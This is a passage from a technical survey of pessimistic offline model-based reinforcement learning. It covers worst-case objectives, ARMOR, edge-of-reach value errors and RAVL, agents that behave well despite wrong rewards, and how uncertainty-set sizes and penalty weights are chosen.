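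The weights penalize a learner heavily for missing a good action that the data cover well, and lightly for missing one that the data barely cover. Jin and colleagues' lower bound uses the same weighting, because it divides the loss by the uncertainty on the optimal policy's path. This is a reasonable way to judge a learner, since it can't learn what the data don't contain. But a missed treatment does the same harm to the people affected whether or not the data could have revealed it.

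Xiao and colleagues also mention an older justification from decision theory. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must rank options by their worst case over a set of probability distributions. One of those axioms is aversion to uncertainty, so the result mostly supports pessimism for people who already dislike uncertainty.

### Three targets for the worst case

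All of the targets considered here have the form

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}_D} \big[ J_M(\pi) - b(M) \big],$$

where $M$ is a model in the data-consistent set and $b(M)$ is a benchmark that may vary from model to model. Setting $b(M) = 0$ gives the worst-case return. If $b(M)$ is the return of an existing policy in the same model, the agent maximizes its guaranteed improvement over that policy. If $b(M)$ is the highest return that any policy could get in that model, the agent minimizes its worst-case regret.

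When the model is known, the benchmark is a constant and all three targets give the same policy. An agent that can explore will eventually learn enough for the difference not to matter, but an offline agent can't resolve its uncertainty, so the targets can give different policies. The next table applies them to the running example for an agent that must commit to one action and whose existing policy is A.

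| Target | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 0.468 | 0.50 | 0.25 | B |
| Worst-case improvement over A | 0 | −0.03 | −0.28 | A |
| Worst-case regret (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.45 | C |

B has the highest guaranteed return, but its mean might be 0.50 while A's is 0.532, so an agent that must not do worse than A keeps A. The regret of picking B could be as high as 0.50, if C always succeeds. Picking C has the smallest worst-case regret, at $0.70 - 0.25 = 0.45$.

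### Improvement over an existing policy

Hospitals and companies usually already have a policy, and their main worry is often that a new one will be worse. The usual safeguard is to accept a new policy only if its worst-case return exceeds the old policy's best-case return. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, pointed out that this test is too strict because it evaluates the two policies under different models, so the old policy would fail the test against itself if the data left its return uncertain.

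They illustrate this with an environment where one state is well understood and another may be worth either 10 or −10. An old policy and a new one act identically in the uncertain state, but the new one earns 1 more in the well-understood state. The old policy therefore returns 10 or −10, and the new one returns 11 or −9. The new policy is better by 1 under either model, but the usual test rejects it because its worst-case return, −9, is below the old policy's best-case return, 10. Maximizing the worst-case difference between the two policies' returns under the same model avoids this, because uncertainty that affects both equally cancels out.

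Randomizing can also help with this target. In another of their examples, the first action improves on the baseline by 1 under one model and by 0 under the other, and the second action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected improvement of one half under both models.

Comparing two policies under the same model makes the computation harder. Petrik and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, where planning for worst-case return is easy. The adversary must find a single model that is bad for the new policy and good for the old one, even though both policies may visit the same states. The difficulty disappears if the agent knows exactly how the environment responds to the old policy's actions, because the old policy's return is then a fixed number and the problem becomes an ordinary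 robust MDP.

The practical algorithm sets the model error to zero for every action that the existing policy would take, as if the model were exact there. In a simulated website problem, the algorithm reliably improved on the existing policy, and its advantage over other methods was largest when data were scarce. With few samples, an agent that treated its fitted model as correct could do much worse than the existing policy. The algorithm also did best in most cases on a battery-trading problem with uncertain electricity prices, although those results are averages over only five runs.

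### ATAC and ARMOR

Cheng and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks in 2022 with ATAC, which trains a policy against the Q-function that makes it look worst relative to the policy that collected the data. For a known range of hyperparameter settings, ATAC guarantees that the trained policy is no worse than the one that collected the data, a property they call robust policy improvement.

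In many applications, the policy to beat is not the one that collected the data. A robot's dataset may come from a different task, for example. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore extended the guarantee to any reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that the agent can query. Their algorithm, ARMOR, uses an adversarial model instead of an adversarial Q-function:

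$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}_{\alpha}} \big[ J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \big].$$

The set $\mathcal{M}_{\alpha}$ contains the models whose total fitting loss on the data is within $\alpha$ of the lowest. The reference policy's improvement over itself is 0 under every model, so the learned policy, which maximizes worst-case improvement over the reference policy, has a worst-case improvement of at least 0. If the set contains the true model, the learned policy's true improvement is at least its worst-case improvement, so it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference policy.

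The argument holds for every $\alpha$ large enough to include the true model, which is why ARMOR works across a wide range of settings. If $\alpha$ is too large, the adversary has more models to choose from and the agent stays closer to the reference policy, but the agent still does no worse than the reference. The proof also doesn't require the data to cover the reference policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1.0 at the right. The data contain only moves to the left, while the reference policy always goes right. An ordinary offline method goes left. ARMOR's adversary can choose a model in which going right earns a high reward, so the agent has to copy the reference to avoid doing worse than it in that model.

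Finding the best policy that the data cover requires a well-chosen $\alpha$. In that case, the loss against any comparator $\pi_c$ is at most a constant times

$$\left(\sqrt{C^{\dagger}_{\pi_c}} + \sqrt{C^{\dagger}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\right) \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. If the reference is the policy that collected the data, its coefficient is 1 and the bound is almost the same as CPPO's. With this choice of reference, the agent gets protection against doing worse than current practice at almost no cost in the theory.

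The practical version replaces the limit $\alpha$ with weights in a loss function. It trains one model network together with a critic, which learns to give the agent's actions lower values than the reference's actions while staying consistent with the model. One weight, $\beta$, sets how strongly the loss enforces that consistency, and a smaller $\beta$ means more pessimism.

If no reference policy is supplied, ARMOR trains one to imitate the recorded actions. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets other than the random ones, it averaged 87.6, compared with 88.0 for ATAC and 83.7 for RAMBO. MOBILE's published scores are well above all three. When Bhardwaj and colleagues stopped the critic from influencing the model, ARMOR's average fell only to 84.7, so the adversarial model adds about three points. They suggest that the adversarial critic provides enough pessimism to make up for most of the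 adversarial model's absence.

The ARMOR paper tested the guarantee on 14 datasets, using a reference policy trained on separate expert data. ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 and clearly better on five. "No worse" means that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient standard when results are noisy. The reference still helped a lot on tasks such as hammering and opening a door, where ARMOR had learned almost nothing from the offline data alone.

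The guarantee's usefulness depends on how well the reference policy performs. On Walker2D's medium dataset, ARMOR scored 90.7 when its reference was a copy of the recorded behaviour. When the reference was a policy copied from random data, which itself scores 0, ARMOR scored 23.6 at the best of ten values of $\beta$. Part of this gap may come from how training starts, because with an outside reference the agent learns a correction to the reference's actions. Training this way lowered the score from 90.7 to 79.0 even with the better reference. Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can fail if the adversary is too weak to find a bad model, which is always possible with neural networks.

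### What the reference policy decides

Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that ARMOR can't improve its own output, so running it repeatedly, with each result as the next reference, won't lead to the best policy that the data allow. They also proved that ARMOR can't improve the policy with the highest worst-case return, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, or the optimal policy for any single model in the set, including the most optimistic one.

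In the running example, each of the three actions is the best under some model in the set, so no other action is guaranteed to beat it. An agent whose existing policy is C would therefore keep C, even though C has the lowest worst case of the three. More data can justify a switch. If B had 214 tries with the same average, its interval would lie entirely above A's, and an agent whose existing policy is A would switch to B.

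Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the reference policy is part of the goal, and that it makes no sense to ask whether maximizing return or minimizing regret is better in general. They use this to answer Xiao and colleagues, whose rules are pessimistic about return but whose analysis measures regret. On this view, pessimism's lack of advantage in that analysis is unsurprising.

The reply is only partly convincing. Rashidinejad and colleagues also measure the shortfall against the best policy, and they find an advantage for pessimism about return. The two studies disagree mainly because only one assumes that the data cover the best action.

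### What each target assumes about the cost of error

An agent that maximizes worst-case return compares options only by how bad their outcomes could be. It gives no weight to missed opportunities, so C's chance of being excellent has no effect on its choice. This suits decisions where a result below some level would be disastrous, such as choosing the dose of a drug with a narrow safety margin.

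Maximizing the worst-case improvement over an existing policy makes sense when people will judge a new system against current practice. In the running example, the agent keeps A to avoid a possible loss of 0.03, even though B's estimated mean is 0.10 higher. That choice is too cautious unless even a slight decline would be unacceptable. An organization that could tolerate a loss of 0.04 could choose B.

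Regret counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss of the same size. This brings the agent closer to optimism, but it can still choose differently from an optimist. If C had one fewer success, its interval would run from 0 to 1. An optimist would still pick C, but C's worst-case regret would rise to 0.70, so the regret-minimizing agent would pick B.

If that agent may randomize, it takes B about 47% of the time and C about 53% with the original data, which cuts its worst-case regret from 0.45 to 0.24. This gives it some protection against both mistakes, but its worst-case return is 0.37, compared with 0.50 for always taking B.

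## What pessimism prevents in practice

Experiments from 2024 suggest that on the standard benchmarks, pessimism mostly prevents errors caused by untrained critic values. Practical algorithms cut their imagined rollouts short and rely on the critic's value for the last state, and some of those values are never trained. The usual justification for pessimism is different: it stops policies from exploiting a model's errors in poorly covered states. Separate experiments from 2023 found that pessimistic agents can behave well even when every reward in the dataset is wrong. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that pessimism worked for the usual reason, or that the agent used the reward at all.

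### The evidence for model exploitation

Rigter and colleagues' small test problem with several clusters of actions isolates the usual explanation quite well. Each episode ends after a single action, so bootstrapping can't have caused the overestimates that RAMBO's adversary gradually removed.

Prediction errors also accumulate in longer problems, as Ni and colleagues measured on HalfCheetah. Removing RAMBO's adversary or MC-ETM's penalty lowers the benchmark scores, which shows that pessimism helps. But an uncertainty penalty lowers values far from the data regardless of why they were too high, so these ablations don't show whether the model or the critic caused the overestimates.

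### Replacing the learned model with the exact one

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) separated the two causes by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics, which removed all model error. They kept the rest of the training procedure, including the short rollouts. The penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero without model error, so one experiment covers all three methods. If model error were the only problem, this should have been the easiest possible setting.

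The table shows the scores with the learned model, where MOBILE's penalty is active, followed by the scores with the exact model.

| Robot | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker2D | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

With the exact model, the average score falls from 96.7 to 38.5. Five of the nine scores drop by more than 80%, while two HalfCheetah scores hardly change. Those two scores have the same mean and standard deviation as each other with the exact model, so one could be a copying error. On Walker2D's medium-expert dataset, Sims and colleagues also gradually moved the model's predictions from the learned values to the true ones. MOPO failed as the model improved, even though they retuned its penalty weight.

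The experiment shows that something other than model error can ruin these algorithms, which makes it a useful diagnosis even though nobody would deliberately combine an exact model with five-step rollouts. It does not quite show that every penalty-based method fails. MOPO's penalty measures the randomness that the model predicts, and it vanishes here because the simulated robots move deterministically. In a random environment, an exact model would still predict randomness, so MOPO would keep some of its penalty. The original version of MOReL might also avoid the collapse, because it can use rollouts of up to 500 steps.

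### States that only the last step can reach

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to what they call edge-of-reach states. Let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability (or density) of being in state $s$ at step $t$ of a rollout that starts from a recorded state and follows policy $\pi$. With rollouts of $k$ steps, a state is edge-of-reach if

$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0 \text{ for some } \pi, \qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0 \text{ for all } \pi \text{ and all } t < k.$$

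For models with random transitions, they replace the zero with a small threshold.

Suppose every rollout starts in state A and lasts two steps. One rollout goes from A to B to C, and another from A to C to D. The only way to reach D is through C, so no policy can get there in fewer than two steps. The agent learns from the following transitions.

| Transition | Value that the update changes | Value that the update relies on |
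|---|---|---|
| A to B | A | B |
| B to C | B | C |
| A to C | A | C |
| C to D | C | D |

C is the last state of the first rollout, but this does no harm because the second rollout continues past C, so the agent sees what follows and can correct C's value. D appears only in the last column. Its value influences the value of C, and through C the values of A and B, but no update changes D's value directly. More rollouts don't help, because all of them stop before the agent can try an action in D.

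Suppose all rewards are 0, so every true value is 0, and the critic's initial estimate for D is 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the updates raise C to 9.9 and A to about 9.8. If the estimate had been −10, the agent would have avoided D and lost nothing. Maximization therefore turns arbitrary errors into overestimates, as it does in model-free methods for actions missing from the data.

Sims and colleagues prove that an error $\epsilon$ in the value of the last state adds an error of $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ at step $t$. This error is bounded by itself, and values explode only if the critic generalizes. When a neural network raises its value for C, it usually raises its value for D too, because the two values share parameters. If D's value always stays 5% above C's, each update multiplies C's value by $0.99 \times 1.05 = 1.0395$, and a value of 1 passes $10^{10}$ after about 600 updates.

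### Ruling out inflated rewards

In Sims and colleagues' runs with a learned model and no penalty, the critic's values grew beyond $10^{10}$. For values this large to match the returns in the model at $\gamma = 0.99$, the model would have to predict rewards of about $10^8$ at every step. The rewards the agent collected in the model were below 10 and no higher than the true rewards.

| Dataset | Mean reward per step in the model | Mean reward per step under the true dynamics |
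|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2D medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

This rules out the simplest version of model exploitation, in which the policy exploits states where the model predicts enormous rewards. Model and critic errors may also combine: the model could predict a next state that can't occur, and the critic could then overrate that state because it wasn't trained there. The exact-model experiment shows that the collapse can happen without model error, but it doesn't measure how much model error adds when the model is learned.

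A toy experiment tests the role of the untrained values more directly. The state is a point in the plane, and each action moves it. The agent trains with the true dynamics, on rollouts that start inside a square and last 10 steps, while real episodes last 30. Performance improved for the first 25 passes of training. The policy then began to move toward state-action pairs it hadn't tried, and after about 160 passes it reached edge-of-reach states. The value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of reward.

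Sims and colleagues then repeated the run but supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states. The agent learned a good policy, even though the correction affected 0.4% of the states it encountered. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, because the intervention changed nothing else.

The formal definition of edge-of-reach states is less useful for predicting how much harm to expect. With one-step rollouts in a continuous environment, nearly every imagined next state is edge-of-reach, because it almost never exactly matches a recorded state. Many of these states are close to states the critic was trained on, and its estimates there may be fine. The risk presumably grows the further the critic has to extrapolate.

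### RAVL and its scores

The fix that Sims and colleagues propose, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), applies pessimism to the critic instead of the model. It trains $N$ Q-functions and uses the lowest of their values in every target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s', \pi(s')).$$

The Q-functions tend to give similar values where they have training data, so taking the minimum changes little. Their values differ more at edge-of-reach states, so taking the minimum there lowers the target. An extra loss term from EDAC keeps the Q-functions diverse. RAVL uses 10 Q-functions on every locomotion dataset except one, where it uses 30.

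EDAC applies the same minimum to recorded transitions. The policy's preferred actions often differ from the recorded ones, so EDAC discourages new actions in general. RAVL trains on rollouts of the current policy, which already contain those actions. The states that remain unfamiliar are mostly those at the ends of the rollouts, so the agent is freer to depart from the recorded behaviour.

With the exact model, RAVL averages 96.0 on the nine datasets where MOBILE's procedure averages 38.5. With a learned model and no penalty on model uncertainty, it averages 77.3 on the usual 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC. So an agent can achieve most of a leading penalty method's performance without estimating model uncertainty. However, RAVL took some retuning to do well with both models. Sims and colleagues chose a new weight for the diversity term when they switched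 to the exact model, and on Walker2D the weight rose from 1 or 10 to 100 or 200.

The RAVL paper suggests that existing penalties work by accident, because model uncertainty is high in the same places where the critic lacks training. The evidence for this is modest. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's Q-functions was 0.49 on one Hopper dataset, 0.43 on one Walker2D dataset and 0.27 on one HalfCheetah dataset. Even on the Hopper dataset, the penalty accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the disagreement.

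Model errors probably matter more when the model is harder to learn. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models for the main benchmarks are very accurate over short rollouts. When they tested RAVL on tasks where the agent sees only camera images, they kept a penalty on model uncertainty because it improved performance. With the penalty, RAVL averaged 37.6 on these tasks, compared with 35.5 for the method it was built on.

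There are alternatives to lowering the last state's value. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) describes an algorithm that stops a rollout when the policy strays too far from the recorded behaviour and then makes no update that would rely on the value beyond that point. The NEUBAY paper extends Sims and colleagues' analysis, and its algorithm uses rollouts of hundreds of steps so that the last value has little effect. With shorter rollouts, the algorithm overestimates values and scores near zero, which is the best independent support for the diagnosis so far. But *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, from March 2026, still gives the older explanation, that pessimism is needed because the policy visits regions where the model predicts badly.

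### What this implies for adversarial models

CPPO's exact objective avoids the same collapse even if its worst-case set shrinks to the true model and the pessimism disappears. The return $J_P(\pi)$ covers the whole future under model $P$ and uses no untrained value. When only the true model is left in the set, worst-case return equals true return, and CPPO picks the best policy.

The practical algorithms are more exposed because they estimate returns from short rollouts and a critic. Sims and colleagues write that, as models improve, adversarial methods such as RAMBO fail in the same way, but they didn't test any, so the predictions below are inferred from how the algorithms work.

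- If RAMBO's model were exact and frozen, the adversary could change nothing. What remained would be ordinary training on rollouts of two or five steps, essentially the procedure that collapsed.
- If RAMBO started from an exact model and kept training it, the adversary could still make the model wrong outside the data, because $\lambda$ is fixed and the fitting term covers only recorded pairs. It would push predictions away from states that the critic rates highly, including overrated edge-of-reach states. This might prevent the collapse, but by spoiling a correct model and without ever training the missing values.
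- ROMI's reweighting has no effect on a model that already fits a deterministic environment perfectly, so ROMI should be as vulnerable as a penalty method.

Rigter and colleagues' results are weak evidence that an adversary doesn't reliably prevent the critic's value estimates from becoming far too large. For each run, they recorded the average value estimate and the variance of that average over the last 100 iterations. Rewards of about 4 per step imply values of roughly 400, so an estimate in the hundreds is plausible but one in the millions is not. These are the results for Walker2D with five-step rollouts.

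| Dataset | Score with adversary | Reading | Score without adversary | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2 | 120 million | 11.5 | 2.5 billion |
| Medium | 76.8 | 2,124 | 86.9 | 339 |
| Medium-replay | 62.1 | 4.3 million | 85.0 | 259 |
| Medium-expert | 31.7 | 20 million | 50.8 | 6.9 billion |

Even if the variance accounts for all of the 20 million, the average value estimate was fluctuating by about 4,500. Turning on the adversary lowered the reading on two datasets and raised it on the other two. The readings show that the critic can become unstable with or without an adversary, but not whether values drifted up, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts, or down, as an overly strong adversary would cause. Some readings without an adversary were plausible, so short rollouts don't always make the values explode.

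An easy and direct test would be to run RAMBO and ROMI with the true dynamics and unchanged rollout lengths, and check whether their value estimates diverge.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on datasets whose rewards they had replaced. In one version every reward was zero, in another each was a random number between 0 and 1, and in a third each was the negative of the true reward. On several datasets, agents trained on the replaced rewards still did better than the recorded behaviour, and in a few cases they did better than agents trained on the true reward.

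Pessimism gives an agent a reason to stay where the data are, even when the rewards carry no information. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct". Suppose that all recorded rewards are 0 and the agent assumes a reward of −1 forever once it leaves the data. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that leaves after 10 steps has a value of about −90, one that leaves after 200 steps has about −13, and one that never leaves has 0. This effect requires the assumed value outside the data to be lower than the values inside, so an agent that knew every reward was 0 would lose nothing by leaving.

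More formally, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm trained on a reward $\tilde{r}$ approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_{\tilde{r}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{d^{D}(s_t,a_t) = 0\}\right] \le 0,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 whenever the policy visits a state-action pair that the data can't contain. The proof uses the fact that such an algorithm does well under every reward function that agrees with the recorded rewards and differs only outside the data. One of these functions subtracts a huge penalty for leaving, so the learned policy must rarely leave.

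The proof covers CPPO, MOPO, MOReL and ARMOR, as well as several model-free methods. The experiments used only model-free algorithms, so they don't show whether the practical model-based versions behave the same way. Sims and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, since an algorithm whose penalty has vanished is no longer pushed to stay near the data.

### The data property it needs

Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues call this condition a positive data bias. The negated reward is the hardest test, because the agent then prefers the policy with the lowest true return among those that stay within the data. If even that policy does well, its performance is due almost entirely to the data.

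A common source of this bias is the length of the recorded trajectories. Hopper and Walker2D episodes end when the robot falls, so long trajectories come from robots that stayed upright, and in most of these datasets they also have higher returns. The agent can stay within the data for a long time only by not falling. Li and colleagues removed the transitions that mark a fall before training on wrong rewards. Otherwise the agent would have learned that a fall ends the episode, and with negated rewards, ending early could increase the return.

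Imitating individual actions isn't enough to get this effect. In a small grid world, recordings stopped early if the agent touched lava but could continue indefinitely if it reached the goal. Pessimistic value iteration found the goal with all three wrong rewards. A policy that imitated the recorded actions failed because some of them led towards the lava.

The effect disappears when the data lack the bias. All HalfCheetah recordings have the same length, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset, where full-length trajectories score anywhere from 0 to nearly 100, performance fell as the reward became more wrong. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2D contain many ways to stay upright, and agents generally needed the true reward to choose well among them. The effect also depends on the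 algorithm, since CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on Walker2D.

### How a faulty reward stays hidden

The same robustness makes it hard to notice that a reward is wrong. Suppose a hospital trains a pessimistic agent on the records of competent doctors, and a programming mistake reverses the sign of the reward. If every treatment in the records is reasonable, the agent will behave reasonably, and testing may not reveal the mistake. The hospital then adds records from a wider range of treatments, which is normally an improvement. The agent can now choose some bad treatments while staying within the data, and the reversed reward leads it to do so.

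Benchmarks have this weakness as well. Eight of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets come from Hopper and Walker2D, so a high average may partly reflect an algorithm's tendency to stay near the data. Li and colleagues recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards too, as a control. They estimate a dataset's bias by

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negative}}),\, 0\}},$$

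where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents gets 80, the estimate is 5. If that agent gets 20, it is 1.25. For the expert datasets of Hopper and Walker2D the estimate was infinite, which means that all three wrong rewards led to returns at least as high as the estimated best. A score on those datasets says almost nothing about whether an algorithm can use a reward.

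The bias can also work against the designer. If the data contain mostly behaviour the designer doesn't want, a pessimistic agent will stay close to it even when the reward is correct.

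## How large the set should be and what happens when it misses the truth

The guarantees for worst-case planning assume that the data-consistent set contains the true environment. If the set is too small, it may exclude the true environment, and then the worst-case return is no longer a reliable lower bound. If it is too large, almost every unfamiliar action has a very low worst-case return. The theory gives the rate at which the set can shrink as data accumulate, but not a usable size. Researchers therefore usually choose the size, or the penalty weight that plays the same role, by testing policies in the true environment, which an offline learner can't do. The environment may also change after the data are collected, and that risk needs a separate allowance because it doesn't shrink with more data.

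### Too small and too large

In the running example, a designer who wants 95% confidence has to multiply the interval widths by a factor that depends on what should hold with 95% probability. The table uses Hoeffding's inequality and, in the last two rows, divides the 5% chance of failure equally among the possible errors.

| What should hold with 95% probability | Factor | Worst case for A | For B | For C | Choice |
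|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each interval, taken separately | 1.36 | 0.457 | 0.464 | 0.07 | B |
| All three lower ends | 1.43 | 0.455 | 0.457 | 0.03 | B |
| All three intervals | 1.55 | 0.451 | 0.445 | 0 | A |

All three are reasonable readings of "95% confidence", but the last one changes the decision. With a factor of 16 or more, every action has a worst case of 0, so the agent has no basis for choosing.

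If the set misses the true model, the argument behind CPPO's guarantee gains a second term:

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \big[J(\pi_c) - \underline{J}(\pi_c)\big] + \big[\underline{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi})\big].$$

The second bracket is the learned policy's worst-case return minus its true return. It can be positive only when the set excludes the true model, and its size then depends on how well the data cover the learned policy, a dependence that pessimism was supposed to remove.

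Some misses do no harm. With the original intervals, a true mean of 0.20 for C would lie outside the set, but the agent picks B, whose lower bound could still be correct. A true mean of 0.45 for B would be worse, because the agent would pick B even though its true mean is below its lower bound of 0.50.

### Why the theory gives no usable number

CPPO's budget $\xi$ is proportional to $\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)/n$, with a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar set for a problem with $H$ steps and $n$ recorded trajectories. They limit the average squared distance from the maximum-likelihood model, where the distance is twice the total variation, to

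$$\xi = \frac{c_1 \ln(c_2 H N/\delta)}{n}.$$

$N$ is the number of narrow bands needed to cover the model class. The theorem doesn't give values for $c_1$ or $c_2$. For an environment with finitely many states, Blanchet and colleagues bound $\ln N$ by $2|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|\ln n$.

With 100 states, 4 actions, a million trajectories and $c_1 = 1$, this bound gives $\xi \approx 1.1$. The adversary can then shift every prediction by a total variation of about 0.53, which means moving more than half of the probability. If the records were spread evenly and all next states were equally likely, the fitted model's actual error would be about 0.08. The set is therefore more than six times as wide as it needs to be, even before accounting for the actual value of $c_1$.

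For neural networks the problem is worse because there is no usable value of $N$. Blanchet and colleagues cover a network with one hidden layer whose weights stay within a fixed distance of their initial values, but people don't train dynamics models that way. Counting parameters doesn't help much. If each of 100,000 parameters contributed $\ln n$ to the complexity, a million transitions would give a set about as loose as the one above.

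*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of regret bounds in general. These bounds describe how the loss falls in the long run, but their constants can't be obtained in practice, so a designer can't use them to judge whether a particular dataset is large enough.

### Tuning in the true environment

Many of the scores reported so far, including RAMBO's best total and ROMI's, came from settings that researchers chose by looking at true returns. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) shows most clearly how much choosing settings this way helps. It starts from MOPO, whose designers had chosen $\lambda$ and the rollout length from just two values each, 1 and 5.

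For each of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, Lu and colleagues ran an automatic search over six uncertainty estimates, a wide range of $\lambda$, rollouts of up to 50 steps and ensembles of up to 15 models. Each search took about 200 hours on one GPU. They presumably scored the settings in the true environment, since they mention accurate evaluation without it only as a hope for future work.

The best $\lambda$ found ranged from 0.21 to 39.08, partly because the uncertainty estimates have different scales. But $\lambda$ still ranged from 0.99 to 37.28 on the six datasets where the search picked the same estimate, the ensemble's standard deviation.

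They also tested a simpler rule that uses the same settings everywhere. It adjusts $\lambda$ during training to bring the average penalty on recorded data to a target of 1. The scores below come from an older version of the datasets, so they aren't comparable with the totals in earlier tables.

| Version of MOPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original choice from two values of $\lambda$ and rollout length | 34.2 |
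| One automatic rule for all datasets | 49.0 |
| Better of two automatic rules on each dataset | 57.8 |
| Full search on each dataset | 65.2 |

Keeping the better of two rules adds nearly nine points, and the full search almost doubles the original score. A one- or two-point difference between published algorithms therefore means little unless their designers tuned them with equal effort. The automatic rule also used longer rollouts and a different uncertainty estimate, so $\lambda$ alone doesn't explain the improvement from 34.2 to 49.0.

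Lu and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty estimates track the model's errors where a policy exploits the model. They trained policies without a penalty, kept the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their true ones, and replayed the imagined steps in the simulator. On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the true error was 0.61 on these steps, compared with 0.82 on recorded data from other policies. On Hopper, it was 0.79 in both tests. So on HalfCheetah, at least, the estimate is less reliable where a policy is exploiting the model.

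The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the set-up. Some penalties use the largest disagreement between any two models, which tends to grow as the designer adds models. Ni and colleagues found that uncertainty is very uneven within most datasets, with a small share of pairs far above the average, and that some datasets are more uneven than others. Dividing by the average uncertainty, as they did, therefore doesn't make one $\lambda$ suitable for every dataset.

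### Choosing settings from the data alone

Fellows and colleagues propose a way to avoid these tests. Their approach measures how far a posterior over models is from the truth, using what they call the posterior information loss:

$$\mathcal{I}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim P(\cdot \mid D)}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \rho_\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

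Here the models predict rewards as well as next states, and $\rho_\pi$ is a distribution over the state-action pairs that policy $\pi$ visits, with more weight on early steps. For Gaussian models with a given noise level, the loss splits into $\mathcal{E} + \mathcal{V}$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction and $\mathcal{V}$ is the spread of the individual predictions around that average, both measured relative to the noise.

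A designer can use this split to check whether the set is the right size. If the true model were a typical draw from the posterior, $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ would be about equal. If $\mathcal{E}$ is much larger, the models agree more than their accuracy justifies, so the set is too narrow. If $\mathcal{V}$ is much larger, the set is too wide. Fellows and colleagues therefore choose the model and ensemble settings to keep $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ roughly equal and their sum small.

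They also prove that the Bayes-optimal policy's loss against the best policy is at most

$$2 R \,\sup_{\pi} \sqrt{1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal{I}^{\pi}}{1-\gamma}\right)},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible loss. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound falls below $R$ only if the information loss is below about 0.003 for every policy. This condition involves every policy, including those that the data don't cover. In practice, Fellows and colleagues estimate $\mathcal{E}$ on the recorded data, so the check can pass even if all the models are wrong in the same way somewhere else. The theorem is a reason to prefer a lower information loss, but it doesn't certify the policy that comes out.

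SOReL, an algorithm by Fellows and colleagues, uses predicted return to choose the remaining settings, which control how the policy learns. It runs each trained policy in every model of the ensemble and keeps the setting with the highest median return. The team tested it in five simulated environments, using datasets they had collected to cover a wide range of behaviour. Across settings, predicted and true returns had a correlation of 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.70 on Hopper.

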